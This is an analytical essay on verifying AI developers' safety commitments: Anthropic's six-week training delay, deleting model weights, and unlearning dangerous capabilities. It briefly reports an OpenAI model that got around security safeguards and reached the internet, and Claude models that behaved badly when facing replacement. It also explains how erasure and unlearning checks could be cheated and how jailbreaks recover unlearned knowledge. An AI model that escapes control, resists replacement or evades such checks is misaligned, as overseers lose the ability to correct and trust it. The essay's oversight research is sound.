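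Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that a fake pause would bring out a whistleblower. That argument is stronger here than for a hidden copy of a model, because many employees must know when the next big run is due. Anthropic is also newly listed on the stock market, which makes a false statement about its plans legally risky. But the argument only rules out an outright lie, because an employee who thinks the run would have slipped to late December anyway has little to report.

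Anthropic probably had a run planned for November and moved it. The following records would help determine how much of the six weeks it could have used for training.

| Record | Evidence of an additional delay | Evidence of a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Training schedules since August, with their edit history | A November date that survived several revisions | A November date that first appears shortly before the decision |
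| Chip reservations and usage logs | Chips reserved for the run, then given to other work | Chips promised to post-training or customers all along |
| Data, code and final small-scale tests | Everything ready by mid-November | Work still unfinished in December |
| Start dates of earlier pretraining runs | A gap clearly longer than usual | A gap of the usual length |
| Security and alignment reviews | A specific shortfall that stopped the run | No review until the date had already slipped |
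| Staff transfers | Pretraining staff who moved because of the decision | Staff who had been on security work since September |

The chip reservations would probably be the most informative because they are expensive and staff make them for practical reasons. METR's staff inside Anthropic are well placed to ask for them.

### The limits Anthropic faced anyway

A company can sincerely plan a run that it could not have carried out. A shortage of chips would show up in the reservations. The other likely obstacles are money, law and security.

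Anthropic probably did not delay training for lack of money. It went public on 19 November after raising $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Nolan adds that the announcement came as criticism grew from AI safety advocates, once Anthropic's closest allies.

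The delay would not be additional if Anthropic had enough reason to make it without telling anyone. It could be additional even if it cost Anthropic nothing, and one day's share price is weak evidence of the cost anyway. Praise from critics and investors could lead a company to delay, just as credit revenue can lead a developer to build a wind farm that needs it. (Neither Amodei nor the reports on the delay make this comparison.) If a company slows down only for the praise, the delay is additional.

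Anthropic might have delayed the run for security reasons even if nobody had asked it to slow down, because the weights are among its most valuable property and it would want to protect them from thieves. RogerDearnaley, a third reader of StanislavKrym's post, argues that theft is a growing concern because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder for Chinese companies to distil their models. If Anthropic's security staff would have refused to start the run in November anyway, the delay was an ordinary business decision. The alignment work is harder to explain this way, though customers also prefer well-behaved models.

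If Anthropic's published safety framework already required the higher standard before training, California's Senate Bill 53 would make that requirement legally binding. Amodei's wording suggests that the requirement was new, which makes a legal duty less likely.

### What rivals would have done

A delay at one company postpones a capability for the world only if nobody else gets there first. Let A be the day on which the company would have reached the capability, R the day on which its fastest rival will, and D the number of days by which the company falls behind its original date. Then

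delay for the world = min(A + D, R) − min(A, R)

where min means the earlier of the two dates. Suppose A is day 100 and D is 42. If the rival arrives on day 130, the world gains 30 days. If the rival arrives on day 105, it gains five, and if the rival was ahead all along it gains nothing. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so any of these cases is possible.

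The formula treats the rival's date as fixed, but rivals react. They may slow down too, which makes the gain larger, or they may hurry to take the lead.

Rivals also affect whether the company would have slowed down without a commitment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. RogerDearnaley thinks OpenAI lost about as much time as Anthropic has now given up. When a company's main rival has just lost several weeks, the company can delay some of its own work without losing ground, so Anthropic might have used the chance to do its security work even without a public commitment.

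### Why six weeks may amount to two or three days

Starting a training run six weeks late delays dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect and got a median delay of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

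The estimate of two or three days depends mainly on the assumption that research continues while the run waits. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods, with help from existing AI models, so a run that starts in January should be better than one started in November. Amodei makes the same point in a footnote but implies a much longer delay. If dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days late, research has made up well over 90 per cent of the six weeks, which is hard to square with "far from all". The two estimates may not be comparable, since Amodei seems to mean Anthropic's own schedule, while the forecast is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. Either way, the delay is clearly shorter than six weeks, but the exact figure is unreliable.

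The 14-day waiting period looks more useful in the same model if Anthropic maintains it throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. The median delay is then about two weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period probably has more effect than a late start because it delays the use of each new best model in research. The later milestone is delayed more because each late model also delays its successors.

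Even four weeks is much less than the 84 days Häggström calculated. Häggström assumed, for the sake of argument, that no progress happens during each wait.

Lifland also modelled the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation. Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model, and calls this generous. Under these assumptions, the rule would have delayed the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland warns that these figures are medians of wide distributions and highly uncertain. Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance the frontier, so the forecast of two and four weeks may be generous too.

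The 5 to 7 per cent is only coincidentally close to the 6 per cent of forest credits that matched a real reduction in the study by West and colleagues. The forest figure estimates past results, whereas the AI figure is a forecast that divides a delay in dangerous capabilities by a delay in starting a training run. Anthropic never claimed that the two delays would be equal. The forecast also depends on all six weeks being additional. If the run would have slipped by three weeks anyway, the effect of the decision is even smaller.

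The forecast also doesn't count what Anthropic does with the time. A hundred people working for six weeks do about as much work as one person would in 12 years. If Anthropic claims that it guarded its weights better by the time training began, the relevant baseline is how well it would have guarded them without the delay. Two or three days of capability progress have little to do with that baseline.

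### Marginal-risk clauses

Some developers' safety policies include a baseline based on their rivals. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists, such as the models of an earlier year or the company's own last model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider assessing marginal risk sensible in general. But they found that, as of October 2025, the frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) also referred to competitors' models. Such a company might weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

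Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be "small". Its original 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It had to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Meta counted a model as a critical risk only if the feared scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, that is an additionality test for harm, and neither of two equally dangerous models would count as a critical risk, because the harm could occur without either one.

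These clauses make some sense, because strict safeguards cost money and achieve little if a would-be attacker can use another company's model. But a developer can rarely be sure that a rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, since companies struggle to judge even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections while it was still unsure whether the model needed them.

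Williams and colleagues also say that total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Other risks grow even if these conditions hold. More people get harmful medical advice if a second popular chatbot gives it, and if two models each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 per cent.

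The larger problem is that each company's safeguards are part of the next company's baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests and company B releases an equally capable model that blocks 90 per cent. A lowers its figure to 89 and calls the one-point difference from B small. B then compares itself with A and goes down to 88. After ten cuts in all, A is at 81 per cent and B is at 80, and B lets through twice as many dangerous requests as it did at the start. Every cut after A's first was two points, and each left the company only one point below its competitor's current model. Williams and colleagues call this gradual slide a "boiling frog" dynamic, and also warn of a sudden "race to the bottom" in which one careless company sets the standard for the rest.

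OpenAI's condition would stop the spiral, because a company that must stay above its rival can't undercut it, but the standard could still fall to just above the worst company's level. If a newcomer blocked only 60 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 61 per cent, as long as it judged that the overall risk had not grown meaningfully.

### Whether additionality is the right test

Meta's wording points to a weakness in additionality. When two companies hold the same dangerous model, they prevent the harm only if both hold back. Neither can prevent it alone, so neither's restraint is additional. Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without its negligence, but some legal systems hold all five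 liable.

A rule can also be worth having for a company that already complies with it. A promise that changes nothing this year may constrain the company next year, when a rival is closer or money is tighter, and other companies can plan around it in the meantime. After the slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI late in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Lifland values the 14-day waiting period partly as practice for longer ones, which it can provide even if the first few waits slow no one down.

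Amodei's main defence of going first is that others will follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His essay gives hiring as an example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

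Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring story but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get the job, which would mislead rivals about its importance. Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so it pulls its rivals along in that race as well as in the one over standards. That is a bad trade if, as Mowshowitz thinks, even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

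The timing doesn't yet show that anyone has followed Anthropic's six-week delay. OpenAI delayed training two months earlier, after an incident of its own. Its leaders published an essay calling for shared safety standards later on the same day as Amodei's, but a few hours is too little time to change a policy. The evidence would be better if a rival postponed a run with no incident to explain it and gave Anthropic's delay as a reason. Even then, the rival might have slowed down anyway, so an appeal to precedent still depends on additionality, now applied to the whole industry's behaviour.

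How much additionality matters depends on what the commitment is for. Carbon credits needed additionality because a false credit excused real emissions. This comparison, too, is absent from the debate over the delay. A delay that would have happened anyway does no such harm unless somebody gives something up in exchange for it. For example, a regulator might drop a planned rule, or a rival might agree to slow down. Amodei has so far used the delay to argue for mandatory rules, including a waiting period at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. If Anthropic ever cites its six weeks as a reason to do without such rules, it should have to produce the chip reservations.

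## Checking that model weights have been deleted

Verifying deletion doesn't require reconstructing what a developer had planned, as verifying a delayed training run does, but it is still hard because weights are files, which are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, and at 4 bits per parameter the same model takes up half a terabyte, usually with a modest loss of quality. That fits on one drive the size of a stick of gum, and a 100-gigabit network link could send it off-site in 40 seconds.

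A full check means listing every copy of the weights, erasing them all, proving the erasure and then looking for unlisted copies. The tools for erasing data and proving the erasure are fairly good, but completing the list depends largely on people.

### Listing every copy

A single training run leaves many files that someone could use to run the model or cheaply rebuild it. The sizes below are rough figures for a trillion-parameter model.

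| Copy | Size | Why a developer might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 2 TB | Each group of servers that runs the model has its own copy |
| Compressed version | 0.5 TB | An engineer may have made one for a quick test |
| Checkpoint (a snapshot from partway through training) | 12 to 14 TB | A long run can leave a hundred of them |
| Fine-tuned version | 2 TB, or a few gigabytes if it stores only the changes | It has a new name and perhaps a new owner |
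| Distilled model | Usually much smaller | It contains none of the original weights |
| Backup | Same as the original | Automatic systems make it, often in another city |
| Partner's copy | Same as the original | It may appear only in the partner's records |

Checkpoints are large because they also store the values needed to resume training, and late checkpoints are nearly as good as the finished model. Whether the developer must also delete distilled models depends on what it promised. If it promised to give up a capability, it must delete any distilled model that still has that capability. If thieves already have the weights, or the developer once released them openly, other people will still have copies after the developer deletes its own.

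The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guidance on erasing storage, SP 800-88. In the July 2025 draft of its current edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) presume that an organisation knows where its information is, and warn that one that doesn't will probably lose control of some of it. They also advise planning for erasure while designing a system. For an AI developer, that would mean registering each copy of the weights when it is made, with its location and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Reconstructing the register after two years of experiments is much harder, and even an honest developer could easily miss a copy.

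### Erasing the listed copies

NIST's guidance describes three levels of erasure. Clearing a drive overwrites every location that a user can reach, which prevents ordinary software from recovering the data. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory but may leave the drive usable. Destroying the drive also makes recovery infeasible, and the drive can't be reused. For most technical details, the final edition, published in September 2025, refers readers to the industry standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or a standard approved by the organisation using the guidance (NIST, 2025).

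Overwriting works poorly on flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives. These drives spread data around to limit wear, and they have spare capacity that the user can't see. In the draft's example, a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage shows its user only 900, and old data may survive in the other 124. Repeating the overwrite, which some organisations used to do as many as 39 times, adds very little protection. A drive's built-in erase command can reach the spare areas, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. Physical destruction can also leave data readable. A laboratory may be able to read parts of a drive with a hole shot through it, and Chandramouli and Hibbard would now allow shredding only for the least sensitive data.

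Such remnants probably matter less for weights than for passwords. A thief can use a single surviving password, but 12 per cent of a model, in fragments across several drives, is not a working model. A complete copy that nobody erased is a greater worry than these fragments.

SP 800-88 was also written for owners who want their data gone and fear that a stranger will recover it. A developer who has to delete model weights may want to keep them. The draft includes a sample "certificate of sanitization" for recording an erasure, and checking the result often means confirming that the tool finished without errors. This is decent evidence that a listed drive was erased, but a dishonest developer can keep the weights on an unlisted drive and fill in accurate certificates for all the others.

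### Destroying the key

A developer that encrypts its weights before storing them can delete them by destroying the encryption key. This takes a fraction of a second and makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups that nobody listed. It may be the only workable way to purge data from cloud storage, where the customer has no access to the physical drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on this method if sensitive data may have been on the device before encryption began, or if a copy of the key might survive in a backup or with an outside custodian.

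If the weights are encrypted, the verifier has to look for copies of the key instead of a 2-terabyte file, and a key is typically only 32 bytes long, so a copy is easy to hide. Servers also normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone with enough access to those servers could have saved an unencrypted copy. Destroying the key therefore works very well against forgotten backups but does little to stop deliberate cheating.

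An outside evaluator who is involved from the start could solve part of this problem. Suppose the weights are encrypted with a key that is split into two halves, and the evaluator holds one of them. A tamper-resistant device combines the halves without revealing the whole key. When the weights are due to be deleted, the evaluator destroys that half and can confirm its destruction firsthand. Any unencrypted copy saved while the model was running would survive, but nobody would have to rely on the developer's claim that the key is gone.

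### Proving the erasure

A machine can prove that it has erased its memory even to a verifier who distrusts its software. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed the method for small devices such as industrial sensors, which might be running malicious code. If the device has n bits of memory, the verifier sends it n random bits. The device writes them over everything it holds and then sends them back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that secretly kept k bits of old data had no room for k of the new bits and has to guess them. Its chance of guessing them all is

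2^(−k)

For k = 100, the chance is less than one in a million trillion trillion.

The proof holds if the verifier knows how much memory the device has, nobody has altered the hardware, and the device gets no outside help during the test. These assumptions are reasonable for a sensor on a workbench but harder to guarantee in a data centre, where a technician could plug in another drive, or a second machine could store the random data and supply it on request while the first keeps the weights.

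*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that accounts for the outside helper. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of memory and times each answer, with a limit too short for the machine to fetch the block from a distant helper. In two of the method's three versions, the verifier sends only a short seed, from which the machine computes the data to fill its memory. The computation is designed so that a machine that has discarded a block can't recompute it within the limit.

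If a machine has given up a fraction f of its blocks to keep old data, its chance of passing r random challenges is roughly

(1 − f)^r

If half a terabyte is hidden in a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage, the hidden fraction f is 0.001. The machine would pass 1,000 challenges 37 per cent of the time, but 5,000 challenges less than 1 per cent of the time. At a millisecond each, 5,000 challenges take five seconds. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish such proofs from data-erasure tools, which are also meant to prevent forensic recovery. Their protocols show only that the machine filled its memory with the right data.

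Filling the memory takes much longer than the challenges. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes the firm Amodo Design's tests of this approach on servers with Nvidia's H200 AI chips. Extrapolating from those tests, the firm estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. The disks take the longest. A 1-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took roughly an hour and 35 minutes to fill, so a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than a day. Amodo wants a faster wipe because it hopes to use wipes in checking what AI clusters compute, but a day would not be a serious problem for a single deletion.

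Sending the random data over a network, as in the original method, becomes slow at the scale of a company. Ten petabytes is a plausible total for a large developer's checkpoints and backups. Over a 100-gigabit link, the transfer takes

(10^16 bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10^11 bits per second) = 800,000 seconds

or about nine days, and the machines then have to send the data back. Using several links or generating the data on site would shorten this considerably.

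The developer also has to wipe all the machines at the same time, or it could keep moving the weights to disks that haven't been tested yet. Wiping erases everything else on the machines, so the developer would first move its other models and its customers' data elsewhere, then bring them back. If those files are encrypted, the developer could hide a copy of the supposedly deleted model among them. Amodo expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, which is far too little to hold a large model but more than enough for the key to an encrypted copy stored elsewhere.

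Proofs of erasure are most useful for hardware that is about to change hands, such as leased servers that a partner is returning. They are much less informative about whether a whole company has deleted the weights, because it could keep a copy on a drive that isn't tested.

Quantum physics offers a stronger kind of proof, but not for weights stored as ordinary bits. In quantum certified deletion, one party encrypts a message into quantum states and gives them to a recipient. The recipient can later make a measurement that destroys the message and produces a certificate. A valid certificate proves that the recipient can't read the message, even after getting the key. The proof works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. But anyone with access to weights on an ordinary drive can copy them perfectly, before or after issuing a certificate. Storing the weights in quantum form would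 not help much either, because today's chips need them as ordinary bits to run the model.

### Looking for copies off the list

Verifiers can borrow a method from ecologists, who estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some twice. Two teams search the developer's systems separately, one through storage records and the other through staff accounts, say. If they find a and b copies, and c copies turn up in both searches, then

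estimated total = (a × b) / c

Suppose one team finds 40 copies, the other finds 30, and both teams find 24 of the same copies. The estimated total is 50, but the teams have found only 46, so about four are probably still missing. This works for copies that people have forgotten, but a copy that someone has hidden from both teams won't affect the estimate.

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements is of limited help in finding hidden copies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but it deals with projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and storing weights uses no AI chips. Harack and colleagues also concentrate on chips, because a physical asset is easier to control than data or algorithms. A hidden model needs few chips even when somebody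 uses it. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so four of them could hold the half-terabyte version, and a single eight-chip server could run it for a small team. Monitoring chips would catch a developer that secretly served the model to millions of people, but probably not one that kept it for a few researchers.

The remaining methods are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which all depend on people. Baker and colleagues consider these the most readily available. They say that how well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A hidden copy may involve no accomplices, because one engineer with the right permissions can keep an old model without telling the company. Even a sincere promise by the chief executive is therefore limited evidence. Access logs are probably more useful if they go back to the day the model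 was finished. They can show who read the whole file, and an evaluator can then ask each of those people what happened to the copy.

### When a regulator orders deletion

American regulators have ordered companies to delete models since 2019, so there is some practice to learn from. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the orders to the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) case against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data to target advertisements. The FTC told the company to destroy the data and any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part," from it. Similar orders followed against the photo app Everalbum, the company formerly called Weight Watchers, several data brokers, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used a biased face-recognition system.

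The wording covers much more than the statement "we deleted the model", since a fine-tuned version clearly originates in part from the same data, and a distilled one arguably does too. Some orders required less. The camera maker Ring had to delete affected models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". Amazon, which had kept children's voice recordings to train its Alexa assistant, could keep its existing models and only had to stop using wrongly kept recordings for new ones.

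The companies largely certified their own compliance. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to destroy its models and send the FTC a statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. An executive who knowingly lies in such a statement risks prosecution, but one who believes engineers' mistaken assurances has not committed perjury. FTC orders usually also allow the agency to demand records afterwards. Neither measure is a technical test, and a developer that volunteered one would give better evidence than the law has generally required.

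Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion has advantages over fines. A model can continue to reveal or exploit private data after its owner has deleted the data itself, and a company that can keep the model has less reason to obey the law next time. Deletion also saves a regulator from putting a price on the harm. The objection is that the FTC's formula amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company could have to delete an entire model because of one unlawful file among billions, even if the file contributed nothing to the model's value or to any harm. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to weigh the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and the public, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

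Wilf-Townsend considers the FTC's cases so far plausibly proportionate, but private plaintiffs now ask for much more. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of all OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. As of 2025, no court had ruled on that remedy. A disproportionate order would be harder to verify, because a company that stands to lose its most valuable asset over a minor violation has a strong reason to hide a copy. A developer that chooses to delete a model has less reason to hide a copy, but there is more doubt about how much it gave up.

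### What it costs to make the model again

Suppose the verifier has somehow established that every copy is gone. The developer still has the training data, the code and the people who built the model, so the deletion lasts only until someone decides to train it again. Permanence is then best measured as the cost of doing so, which falls quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so that reaching a given capability takes about a sixth of the computing it took the year before. If a run cost C today, an equally capable model will cost, after t years,

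C / 6^t

A $100 million run would cost about $16.7 million after one year and $2.8 million after two. In just under four years, the cost would fall to $100,000, which a great many people could afford. On the same chips, a 90-day run would take 15 days after one year and two and a half days after two.

These figures are illustrative, and the actual rate is uncertain. If efficiency only tripled each year, the run would still cost $11 million after two years. The formula also leaves out staff, data and failed attempts, which don't become cheaper at the same rate, and falling chip prices, which would lower the cost further. Published costs point in the same general direction. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of about $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas Anthropic's later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model when it came out in 2025, reportedly cost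 "a few tens of millions of dollars".

Distillation can be cheaper still if the developer has kept millions of the deleted model's answers. The FTC's orders deal with part of this problem by requiring companies to delete the unlawful data along with the model. An AI developer could likewise delete the stored outputs, the training recipe and any data essential to the dangerous skill. Deleting the recipe would slow a rebuild but not prevent one, because the engineers would remember most of it and rivals know similar methods.

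Retraining would not normally reproduce the same weights, so whether it reverses a deletion depends on why the weights were deleted. A new model doesn't reverse a deletion meant to remove one person's medical records if it is trained without those records. But if the developer deleted the weights to get rid of a dangerous capability, any model with that capability reverses the deletion, including a better one the developer was already planning to build. Such a deletion has little lasting effect unless the developer also promises not to train a replacement, and an outsider would have to check that promise in much the same way as a pause.

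Carbon programmes specify how long someone must monitor a forest. None of this work on deletion mentions carbon credits, but a developer could set a similar term for its deletion. Each year it would publish the estimated cost and time needed to remake the model, and it would state how low those estimates can fall before it stops counting the capability as gone.

### Deleting a model that nobody needed

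The same gains in efficiency make additionality doubtful. If newer models do the same work for a sixth of the cost, a developer has a strong reason to stop offering an old one and may lose almost nothing by deleting it, even if the deletion sounds like a sacrifice. An assessor should ask for the retirement schedule from before the announcement, the model's recent usage and revenue, and the date a replacement became available. If a model was due for retirement in April and the developer deletes it in March, the commitment shortens its service by only one month.

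Retiring a model doesn't require deleting its weights, though. Keeping 2 terabytes in ordinary cloud storage costs around $50 a month, so a company has hardly any financial reason to erase a retired model, and many probably keep theirs. If a company would otherwise have kept the weights, deleting them is additional, even though the loss of service is not. Deletion prevents very little if the model is an old chatbot weaker than today's open-weight models, but it can achieve much more if the model is unreleased and has a rare skill at designing pathogens, because a thief would want it even if it no longer had any commercial value.

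The strongest evidence of additionality would be a deletion that harms the developer. For example, a developer might delete its best model while customers are still paying for it, or destroy a finished model that it could have released the following week. The FTC's deletion orders often meet this standard because the company would have preferred to keep the model. An assessor would still need to know whether the company had already built a replacement without the disputed data.

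### Reasons to keep the weights

Deletion also destroys models that other people may need. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because some users value a particular model and researchers can still learn from old ones. It also said that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and that keeping their weights might make retirement less of a threat to them. A more speculative reason was that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

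The argument for keeping weights for research is especially strong for safety. If a model causes harm and investigators discover a year later that it had a hidden flaw, they need the weights to find out how the flaw arose and whether the model's successors share it. A developer that deleted the model promptly would have removed a danger but also destroyed the best evidence about it.

The law may require a developer to keep weights it has promised to delete. Parties to a US lawsuit must preserve relevant material, so a developer in OpenAI's position may have to keep as evidence the models that the plaintiff wants the court to order destroyed. US federal agencies can destroy official records only by set procedures, and Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise checking for such duties before erasing anything. A deletion commitment should therefore specify what happens to weights under a legal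 hold. One reasonable arrangement is for an outside evaluator to keep a single encrypted copy offline, log every access, and confirm the copy's destruction when the hold ends. Until then, the developer is withholding the model and should not claim to have deleted it.

Preservation is much easier to verify than deletion because one good copy proves it. An evaluator can record the file's hash today and ask to see the same file run next year. Cryptographers have efficient tests of whether a remote server still holds a file, which Perito and Tsudik contrast with their own task of showing that a device holds nothing else. Anthropic's promise to preserve its released models makes the baseline for them unusually clear. Deleting one would almost certainly be additional, but it would also break the promise.

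## Checking that unlearning has removed a capability

To give up one dangerous skill, a developer can use unlearning to make a copy of its model that still writes code and drafts letters but does no better than chance on questions about dangerous viruses. The copy is much more useful than no model at all, but it is harder to verify that the skill is gone than that a whole model has been deleted, because nobody can tell by looking at billions of weights whether the virology knowledge remains. The developer also usually keeps the original model. Unless it deletes the original, unlearning mostly restricts outsiders who get the copy, and the developer is only withholding the capability.

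Researchers use the word "unlearning" for two goals. The older goal, prompted by privacy law, is to remove the influence of certain data, such as the records of a patient who withdraws consent. The newer goal is to remove a capability, regardless of which data it came from. Lee, Foote and colleagues note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that researchers often apply similar methods to both, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, a model retrained without one virology textbook may have learned the same facts from other texts.

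### Removing the influence of data

The standard definition compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. Let A be the training procedure, D the full dataset, S the part to remove and M the unlearning method. Training involves random choices, so running A many times gives a spread of possible models. Unlearning is exact if

distribution of M(A(D), D, S) = distribution of A(D without S)

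Nobody could then tell from the model, even statistically, whether the developer had unlearned the data or never used it. Approximate unlearning only requires the distance between the two distributions to stay below a set limit. Retraining from scratch without S meets the exact definition, but takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Some methods reduce the computation by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model.

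*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) notes that definitions that compare an unlearned model with a retrained one are generally not auditable. The retrained model usually doesn't exist, so a verifier has nothing to compare the unlearned one with. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) found that the weights alone can't prove unlearning, even in principle.

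At each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can have the same average. For example, two examples that would move a weight by 2 and 4 have an average of 3, as do two others that would move it by 1 and 5. A real batch has to match across all the weights at once, so the match is approximate, but Thudi and colleagues found close enough substitutes for standard models and datasets. They argue that the same final weights could therefore have come from training with or without a person's data. Under a definition of unlearning based on weights, a developer could claim to have unlearned the data without changing the model.

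A log of every training step doesn't solve this, because the developer holds the log. When asked to remove data, the developer can leave the model unchanged and swap the examples in a few log entries. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular unlearning procedure, and that outsiders must be able to inspect the run.

A developer can cheat even when a verifier inspects the training run. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, consider the forgery by Thudi's group unrealistic, but they designed a more practical method. The developer retrains from scratch without the removed data, but wherever a batch would have included a removed example, it substitutes the most similar example it was allowed to keep. The new model therefore learns much of the same thing. Neither rerunning every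 step nor checking cryptographic proofs that the developer computed each one correctly would reveal the cheating, because every step is genuine. An auditor would probably also have to control which examples go into each batch, for instance by supplying the random numbers that select them.

These results are a problem for anyone who wants proof that a model no longer reflects their data. They matter less for dangerous capabilities, because a verifier can test what the model can do, however the developer trained it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys verification methods and divides them into checks on a model's behaviour and checks on its parameters. The useful evidence about a capability comes mostly from behaviour, including behaviour after someone has tampered with the model.

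### How a model unlearns a subject

Most of the experiments use a test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its biology section asks about subjects close to weapons work, such as laboratory techniques for studying viruses, but the answers are not dangerous in themselves. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

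The same researchers introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, known as activations, which represent what the model has made of it so far. RMU trains the model on two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain, and minimises the sum of two penalties:

total penalty = misdirection penalty + preservation penalty

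The misdirection penalty pushes the activations for the forget texts towards a random direction at chosen layers. The preservation penalty keeps the activations for the retain texts close to their original values. The later layers then receive something like noise whenever the subject is virology, and the model answers almost at random. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, RMU cut the WMDP biology score from 70 to 26 per cent, while the score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 64 to 59.

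Other methods train the model to predict the forget texts badly, or to assign equal probability to all possible answers. Some methods presented as unlearning don't change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a family of these methods that corrupt the input, filter the model's reasoning or edit its activations while it runs, and that may suppress an answer while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. If a developer releases the weights of such a model, anyone can run it without these interventions. An assessor should therefore ask early whether the weights have changed.

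### Testing what remains

The easiest test is to rephrase the questions, translate them, or use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. This catches crude unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite earlier work in which a simple change of question format brought back supposedly unlearned facts. But nobody can try every prompt, so a model that passes a thousand of them may still fail on another.

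An evaluator with access to the weights can also use a probe, a small classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's activations. A successful probe is good evidence that the knowledge is still there, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because knowledge can be present in the weights without showing up in the activations. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, even though jailbreaks can still extract answers from those models.

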